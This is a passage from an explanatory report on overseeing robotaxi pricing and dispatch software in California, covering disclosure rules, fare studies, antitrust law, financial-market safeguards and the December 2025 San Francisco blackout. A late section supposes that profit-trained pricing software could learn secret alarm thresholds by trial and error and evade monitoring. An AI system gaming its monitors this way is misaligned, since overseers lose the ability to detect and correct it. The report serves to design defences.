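|---|---|---|
| Trips | 2.23 million | 4.22 million |
| Miles without a passenger or a request (Period 1) | 31% | 26% |
| Miles on the way to a pickup (Period 2) | 14% | 15% |
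| Miles with a passenger (Period 3) | 55% | 59% |
| Average drive to a pickup | 0.84 miles | 0.99 miles |
| Average wait between trips | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 2026 totals, which are slightly incomplete because of redactions, show that cars waited less between trips and drove further to each pickup. This could mean that the fleet was running short of idle cars or that it was spreading into suburbs where riders live further apart, and statewide totals don't show which.

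Outsiders cannot follow individual cars either. Platform Aeronaut found 87 full vehicle identification numbers in Waymo's filings for the first quarter of 2026 and none in its second-quarter filings. Without these numbers, nobody outside the CPUC and Waymo can measure the gaps between one car's trips.

Some secrecy may protect riders. At the concert hall, two rivals could keep the fare at $13 only if each would soon notice when the other put its parked car back on the road. A public feed of every company's fares and car positions would make such moves easier to notice. This is a reason to delay publication or blur the details, but it does not apply to data that only the regulator sees.

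### Uber and Lyft must disclose their fares

California treats ride-hailing with human drivers quite differently. The CPUC's *Decision Resolving Pending Transportation Network Company Claims of Confidentiality* (2025) settled which parts of the companies' annual reports are public:

| | Robotaxis | Ride-hailing with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of reports | Quarterly | Annual |
| Fare | Only whether there was one | Total paid for each ride, public |
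| Miles in each period | For each trip, with monthly totals public | For each trip, public |
| Times of request, pickup and drop-off | Exact, but companies may claim confidentiality | Public, rounded to the nearest 30 minutes |
| Smallest area reported | Census tract, but companies may claim confidentiality | Census block, public |

The California Public Utilities Commission publishes what each Uber or Lyft passenger paid, but it does not routinely collect the fare when one company both sets the fare and directs the car.

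Uber and Lyft fought this disclosure for years, arguing that the data were trade secrets and could reveal where individual people had travelled. Lyft also claimed that disclosure was an unreasonable search and an unlawful taking of its property. The CPUC rejected most of these arguments, reasoning that the public needs the data to judge the companies' effects on traffic, safety and equal access to rides. To protect privacy, it rounded the times and removed exact locations and drivers' identities and pay. San Francisco's taxi drivers' association pointed out in 2023 that a robotaxi has no driver to protect, though its passengers have the same interest in privacy as any others.

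The surges at Reagan National lasted about 20 minutes, so ride-hailing reports with times rounded to the half-hour would obscure when they began and ended. The total paid also doesn't show how much was a surge fee. The City of Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to itemise tolls, taxes and company fees, which at least makes it easier to isolate the fare.

### The 2026 rulemaking leaves out pricing

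The CPUC opened a new proceeding on robotaxis in August 2025. A draft of its *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules* lists the proceeding's topics, which include children who travel alone, shared rides, customer support and privately owned autonomous cars, but not pricing or empty driving. The draft mentions "fare structures" once, as a possible complication if people's own driverless cars joined a ride-hailing platform.

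It also asks whether a platform that sends riders to another company's robotaxis should have to report the same data as the robotaxi company, which could still matter for pricing. In an arrangement like the one in Austin and Atlanta, Uber would have the fares and Waymo would have the records of when each car was charging or out of service, so a regulator might need data from both companies to explain a price.

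In September 2026 Baker (2026), in *Track 1A Decision*, proposed rules on the first five issues. Baker is one of the CPUC's commissioners. The proposal covers:

- exemptions from rules written for cars with drivers, such as inspections of windscreen wipers on cars that have none
- how a company gets its CPUC permit back after the DMV has suspended and then restored its own permit
- public disclosure of where, when and in what conditions a company's cars may operate
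- driverless service at airports
- new vehicle types, including cars built without a steering wheel or pedals

None of these requires a company to report fares or explain its empty miles. Disclosing operating areas could help a little with competition, because it would show whether a company stayed out of a district by choice or because it lacked permission to operate there. San Francisco and Los Angeles wanted broader disclosure. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla replied that the DMV already reviews the operating areas, and Tesla added that they contain trade secrets. Baker mostly sided with the cities on this point but left the underlying technical details private.

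The companies got more of what they wanted on airports. Los Angeles's transport department, a service workers' union and San Francisco's taxi drivers had asked for separate airport data, such as the number of trips and the effect on congestion. Waymo, Zoox, Lyft and Tesla objected that existing reports already cover those trips. Baker's proposal requires the airport's written permission and a plan for passenger safety, but no new data. An airport can still refuse a company access, so it could presumably demand data on waiting cars as a condition, and what happened at Reagan National would give it good reason to do so.

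The CPUC appears to have adopted the proposal in December. Hale (2026), in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*, reports that the commissioners voted 5–0 to allow robotaxi services at airports. An AI-generated passenger guide by 驾驶美学 (2026), *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？*, gives the date as 3 December. It also describes companies with testing permits offering free driverless rides at airports that agree, one of the changes Baker proposed. The final text may differ from the September draft in other ways. The CPUC left the transport of unaccompanied children for a later decision, and it could still add pricing to a later stage of the proceeding.

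### What price checks from outside can show

For now, the best public evidence on robotaxi fares in California comes from Obi, a private company whose app compares ride prices and pickup times. Its first study of Waymo used almost 90,000 rides in San Francisco from late March to late April 2025. The second, which Axios summarised, used nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay from late November 2025 to 1 January 2026.

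| Average fare | Spring 2025 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |
| Tesla | Not included | $8.17 |

Waymo cost 31% more than Uber in the first study and 13% more in the second. The gap narrowed mainly because Uber became more expensive. Tesla's arrival may have put pressure on Waymo's fares, but the two studies differ in area and season, and the second included Christmas and the December power cut. Tesla had about 156 cars to Waymo's roughly 1,000, so it could serve relatively few of the people its low fares attracted, and its customers waited longer.

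The averages also depend on which trips Obi counted. Tesla's average fare was between 41% and 53% of its rivals', but its price per kilometre was about a third of theirs. Short trips may explain the difference, since a minimum fare makes them expensive per kilometre. Alternatively, the companies' samples may have contained different trips.

Obi has a commercial interest in the results, because an app that compares prices is more useful when prices differ. Its figures may still be right, but no regulator can check them against the fares riders paid, since the CPUC does not collect fare data from Waymo. Outside checks matter even more for Tesla. According to 驾驶美学, Tesla is not on the CPUC's list of autonomous vehicle permits and runs its cars, with human safety staff, as an ordinary charter service. The robotaxi reports therefore leave it out.

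Frequent quotes can reveal when a fare jumps, as Schröder and colleagues found at Reagan National, but they cannot reveal why. In the version of the concert hall example with thirty cars, at least four situations lead to a fare of $13.50:

| What happened | Riders at $12 | Cars available | Trips | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three extra people came out | 33 | 30 | 30 | $13.50 |
| The operator parked three cars | 30 | 27 | 27 | $13.50 |
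| Three cars had to charge | 30 | 27 | 27 | $13.50 |
| The operator simply raised the fare | 30 | 30 | 27 | $13.50 |

Someone who collects quotes sees only the last column. The number of trips in the CPUC's data would distinguish the first case from the others, and charging records might identify the third. But the CPUC would not know that the fare had risen, so it would have no particular reason to look at that evening. The quotes and the CPUC's data would be more useful together, but redactions stop outsiders from combining them for individual trips.

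Personalised prices, like those Consumer Reports found at Uber and Lyft, make sampling even harder. Obi's averages cannot show whether two people standing side by side would get the same quote.

### What the new pricing laws cover

Even if a regulator could prove that an operator had parked cars to raise its fares, the operator might not have broken any law. American antitrust law mainly targets agreements between companies and conduct that shuts out rivals. It generally lets a company set high prices on its own.

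California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, extends the state's main antitrust law to *common pricing algorithms*, which are methods used by two or more parties that draw on competitors' data to set or influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also forbids anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another business into adopting the prices it recommends.

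AB 325 could apply if two robotaxi operators bought the same pricing software and it used data from both to recommend fares. Buying the same software would not be illegal without an agreement or coercion. A platform that set the fares for several robotaxi companies would be a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether those companies were "using" its algorithm. Software that one operator wrote and used alone would fall outside the law's definition of a common pricing algorithm, even if it checked rivals' public fares every minute.

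The law therefore also misses the purest form of tacit collusion, in which two operators' separate programs learn to keep the fare at, say, $13 without a common algorithm or an agreement. However, AB 325 makes it easier to bring a case under the state's antitrust law. A plaintiff has to present facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but need not rule out at the start that the companies acted independently. More cases may then reach the stage where a court can order companies to hand over internal records. For a robotaxi operator, these could include the dispatch logs that the CPUC does not routinely receive.

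New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, applies to a single company's own software. A business that uses a customer's personal data to set an individual price must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. The law does not limit the price or require the business to say which data it used or how much the data changed the price.

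Much of what a robotaxi operator does would not require the notice. A surge fee that depends only on the numbers of cars and requests in a zone uses no personal data in this sense. The law also exempts taxis and ride-hailing companies that use a passenger's location only to calculate a fare from the trip's distance and duration. An operator that charged more because of a rider's past trips would probably have to show the notice. Parking three cars outside the concert hall and charging everybody $13.50 would neither require the notice nor violate AB 325.

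## What human monitors would need to see and be able to stop

A fleet of 3,000 cars whose software updates each car's fare every three minutes makes 60,000 pricing decisions an hour. If a person took ten seconds to approve each one, the operator would need 167 people on duty at all times, and more to check where the cars were going. People can still set limits in advance, choose which patterns should raise an alarm, and investigate when one goes off. They also need a way to stop the software without causing further problems.

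Financial markets have faced this problem for years, because trading software also reacts to prices that its own orders change. The comparison is limited, though, because an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade after the market closes, and nobody can undo an empty drive across town or give back an hour a rider spent waiting.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the main American share indexes fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American share and futures markets.

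At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its software aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using human traders and software that took account of price.

High-frequency traders, whose software buys and resells very quickly, bought many of the first contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's software sold faster as trading volume rose, although few new buyers had arrived. Robotaxi software could make a similar mistake if it counted people who cancel and try again for a lower fare as new riders.

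At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange, said the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices had also widened from its usual 0.25 points to 6.5. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through (IFM, 2011). Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the fund kept selling for almost six minutes.

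Many shares kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their software to pause when prices moved too far, which was sensible for each firm. But many firms paused at once, a significant number then withdrew completely, and some shares had almost no buyers left. A few sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below the shares' 2:40 p.m. prices.

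CME Group (2010) credits the exchange's five-second pause with bringing buyers back. The timing supports this, but CME owns the exchange and was defending its own safeguard, and a single event cannot show what would have happened without the pause. The separate pauses by trading firms are a clearer warning for robotaxis. If several operators each withdraw their cars from a district when demand looks strange, riders there may have no cars.

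### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a faulty software update cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

A technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's share orders, and nobody noticed that the eighth was missing it. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an old on-off setting, so orders meant for the new program started the old one on the eighth server. The old program was supposed to use a counter to stop when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the program. In about 45 minutes, the old program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

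Knight had warning before the market opened, when its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old program. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million, but their monitoring screen did not display the limit, raise an alarm or block further orders.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers tried to repair it while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old program on those too.

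The SEC's Market Access Rule already required brokers to block orders that exceeded financial limits or looked like duplicates, and to describe their controls in writing and review them every year. Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate less than five months earlier. Knight's first review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, which was less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost.

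### Limits, bands, halts, kill functions and records

*Pre-trade limits* block an order before it leaves the firm. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop tied to the account's $2 million limit could have acted almost immediately. Knight limited the price of some orders, but its main mistake was sending too many. Similarly, a robotaxi operator that checks only whether each fare is below a cap would not catch its software sending half the fleet to one concert hall. It would also need to limit the number of cars going to each zone, using a separate program that the pricing and dispatch software cannot override.

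*Price bands* prevent trades too far from a recent price but let trading continue inside the band. The SEC was still considering them in 2010, and American exchanges began using them in 2013. They stop absurd trades, such as those at a penny, but a price can still drift because the band moves with it. A fare that rises 5% an hour stays within a band of 5% around the previous hour's fare but is 48% higher after eight hours. A fleet would also need a limit on the total increase.

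*Trading halts* stop trading for a set time so that people can check what is happening. After the flash crash, the SEC began a trial that halted a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. Halts can also speed up a fall. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it closed the market early on two of its first four days. The Chinese regulator acknowledged a *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell before the halt begins. Riders could react the same way if they knew a fleet was about to stop.

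A *kill function* cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. European Union rules have required trading firms to have one since 2018. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of its trading strategies, but none for the system that failed. A kill function still leaves a firm holding the shares it has already bought, and an order to stop dispatching cars would likewise leave those already on the road.

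Records let investigators work out which program did what. The flash crash took minutes, but regulators did not publish their full findings until 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges to build a shared record that tracks each order from start to finish. A fleet's records would need to show the data behind each fare or movement and which software version made the decision, because otherwise an investigator might see that a car had parked but not why.

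### Signals and responses

The thresholds in this table are illustrations, not tested standards:

| Failure | Data that reveals it | Illustrative alarm | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle cars withheld while fares rise | Fare, idle cars and the reason each car is out of service, by zone and minute | Fare over 20% above normal for 15 minutes while more than 25% of nearby cars are idle or parked without a recorded reason | Return the fare to normal and ask why the cars are not in use |
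| Circular trips without passengers | Each car's path, the reason for each empty trip and any bounty | Over 10% of the cars that leave a zone empty return within an hour without carrying a passenger or charging | Pay bounties only for the net gain in cars and inspect the dispatch orders |
| A growing share of cars driving to pickups | Idle cars, cars on the way to riders and pickup times | Fewer than one idle car for every four on the way to riders, for ten minutes | Refuse distant matches and let the fare rise |
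| Repeated overshoot | Missing or extra cars at each count, and cars already on their way | Three swings between shortage and surplus in 30 minutes, none smaller than the last | Block new relocation orders but let cars already on their way arrive |
| Lasting price rises after a rival's cut | Both operators' fares, costs and available cars over several months | Three times in a quarter, one operator cuts its fare, the other retaliates, and both fares then settle above their old level | Test how the software responds to a forced price cut and inform the competition authority |
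| Areas left unserved | Quotes, requests, waits and completed trips by neighbourhood | Completed trips per quote stay below half the city average for four weeks | Check for spare cars and set a minimum level of service |

The 25% figure in the first row comes from the earlier example of a 100-car fleet, where 36 idle cars during a surge were suspicious but 16 were not.

An operator can choose alarm thresholds by checking how often its past records would have crossed them. If the observations in Castillo and colleagues' Manhattan data were spread evenly, an alarm set at fewer than one idle car for every two on the way to riders would go off in five or six half-hour periods a day. At one for every four, it would go off in about two periods every three days. The lower threshold gives staff fewer alarms to handle, but it may miss the start of some wild goose chases.

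Alarms on individual decisions would be much worse, because with 60,000 decisions an hour, a test that was wrong once in a thousand times would produce a false alarm every minute. The alarms in the table are therefore triggered by lasting patterns.

Overshoot and long pickups can develop within minutes, so the first response has to be automatic, with a person checking it afterwards. Collusion and poor service in a neighbourhood take weeks to establish, and an automatic shutdown would be a bad response to either. An investigator needs time to rule out ordinary causes, such as higher electricity prices or a closed bridge.

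Knight's unread emails are a reason to send each alarm to a named person and to show the limit next to the current value. If nobody replied within, say, five minutes, the software could fall back to a safe setting. A company's own staff could do this now, but a regulator in California could not, because the reports it receives are quarterly and leave out the fare.

### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped 1,593 times. In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) reported that only 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, probably mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

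Waymo added that some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic, and that cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of all the stops. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest, which matches the 63 retrievals the SFCTA reported. The SFCTA also reported that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

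Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. In one outage, some lights had failed by noon, and the system coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company then told cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

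Waymo refused to tell the city how many remote workers it had per car, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly requests can pile up. Twenty workers who take 30 seconds over each request can answer 40 a minute. If 60 arrive every minute, 200 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the next one will wait five minutes. Human approval was a reasonable precaution when requests were rare, and Waymo said it had worked in smaller power cuts, but it failed when traffic lights went out across a large part of the city and many cars sent requests at once.

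A commentary from Stanford CIS, Stanford Law School's internet centre, noted that the stopped robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers deal with each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having no power, so cars there ask for help less often. These changes address the delay, but outsiders learned its scale only because Waymo chose to tell them. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a CPUC conference on 9 January, the company mentioned only a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo disclosed the number of stops three weeks later.

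### Why prices, relocation and vehicles need separate controls

California already lets officials stop part of a robotaxi service. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says local emergency officials can order robotaxis out of an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather in which it operates.

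In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them continue on other streets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars had driven into a construction closure and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The ban took effect on 11 November, but the DMV did not announce it until the 17th, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

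Waymo also stopped its own service twice that month. The first pause came after its cars had already caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, the company announced a second pause before a storm arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Pausing before a storm is safer for traffic, though it still leaves people without robotaxis in bad weather.

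The powers in the DMV's announcement don't cover fares or the relocation of idle cars. Limiting fleet size or banning freeway driving may be necessary for safety, but it leaves fewer cars available or makes some trips longer. If the pricing software treats this as an ordinary shortage, it will raise fares. An overseer who can stop cars but not freeze fares has no direct way to prevent that increase.

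Each control helps with some failures and makes others worse:

| Control | What still runs | When it helps | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze fares | Trips and relocation | An operator parks cars to raise the fare | High demand would otherwise send cars on very long pickups |
| Freeze relocation | Trips and changes in fares | Empty cars keep swinging between zones | Most trips go one way and leave an area without cars |
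| Stop vehicles | Nothing, once each car has dropped off its passengers and parked | The cars are driving dangerously | The fault is only in the fares |

In the concert hall example with thirty riders, the operator earned $364.50 by parking three of its thirty cars and charging $13.50. If an overseer freezes the fare at $12, the operator earns $324 with those cars parked and $360 with all thirty running, so it has a reason to bring the three back. A freeze on relocation would not give it that reason, and stopping all the cars would also take the other 27 out of service.

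A fare freeze does little to limit overshoot. In the earlier example with a one-step delay, a monitor could end the shortage by blocking the software's second order of 20 cars and letting the first 20 arrive. But a relocation freeze that also stops cars already on their way would leave the shortage in place and could strand cars that need to charge.

The overseer has to decide in advance which fare to freeze. Freezing the latest fare at 10:00 p.m. would keep the concert hall fare at $22 after the extra cars arrived. Returning to the normal fare avoids that, but it may require a limit on pickup distance, since a low fare at a busy time can leave cars driving long distances to reach passengers. Each freeze should expire after a set time unless someone renews it, so that it doesn't continue just because everyone forgot about it.

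A car that halts in a traffic lane may block an ambulance, so an order to stop needs to let the car finish its trip or reach a safe place, let its passengers out and park. Emergency staff need a faster option for a car that is about to hit someone. Separate controls would make it easier for staff to act early, because freezing relocation in one district disrupts much less than closing the whole service.

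### Operators may learn to avoid the alarms

Operators who know that an alarm goes off at 20% above the normal fare can charge 19% more. They can also record parked cars as recharging, or have them circle the block so they don't count as idle. Secret thresholds would help for a while, but software trained on profit might find them by trial and error if each alarm led to lower fares.

Randomised audits make falsifying records riskier. An inspector could pick charging records at random and compare them with readings from the chargers' electricity meters. If 5% of the records are false, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 45%, and the inspector needs about 300 records to get back to 95%. The fine also has to reflect the chance of getting caught. If a false record earns the operator $50 and inspectors check one in a hundred, the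 fine must be more than $5,000 to make cheating unprofitable.

Audits of this kind can confirm whether a car was really charging, but they can't prove it needed to charge then. To assess that, the inspector would have to compare the car's battery level with the level at which the operator usually charges its cars on quieter evenings.

### Rivals could use published data to coordinate

Rivals could use public data on fares and parked cars to enforce a tacit agreement, so operators could report the details to the regulator in confidence. The regulator could publish averages for each neighbourhood a few months later, which would still let residents see whether their area was getting poor service.

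Delaying publication doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the concert hall example, a rival that took 90 nights to discover an extra car could still deter a company that valued a dollar earned the next night at 99.7 cents or more, and most companies are at least that patient. Rivals can also look up fares in each other's apps, and when Toft and colleagues hid the rival's fares in their simulation, the results hardly changed. Confidentiality therefore matters more for the positions of idle cars and the reasons they are out of service, which are harder to observe than fares.

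Secrecy also limits what a city can check after an event like the power cut. A regulator that keeps the detailed data confidential could share them with city emergency planners under the same restrictions.

### Intervention may cause a shortage

When trading firms paused their software during the flash crash to limit losses, together they left some shares without buyers. Overseers could similarly leave riders without cars by freezing only one operator's fares. Suppose a regulator freezes one operator's fare at $12 while its rival charges $22. Most riders will try the cheaper app, and that operator may run out of nearby cars even if it had enough before. CME Group urged regulators to set uniform price limits across connected financial markets, and a fare freeze would probably also need to cover every operator in the district.

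Operators can look for such effects in simulation before they deploy the software. They should simulate a sudden crowd, slow traffic and a rival fleet, then use each control in turn and count the riders who get no car. They should also test the return to normal service, because a fleet that releases all its cars at once may overshoot again. Waymo's experience with smaller power cuts is a reason to run these tests at full fleet size and to include the remote workers who would have to respond.

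The results will depend on how realistic the simulated riders are. In Toft and colleagues' simulation, riders ignored the expected wait when they chose an operator, so a trial using the same riders could badly underestimate how many people would leave during a freeze. An operator could check the simulation by freezing relocation for 15 minutes in a few randomly chosen zones on quiet evenings and comparing waits and unserved requests there with those in similar zones without a freeze.
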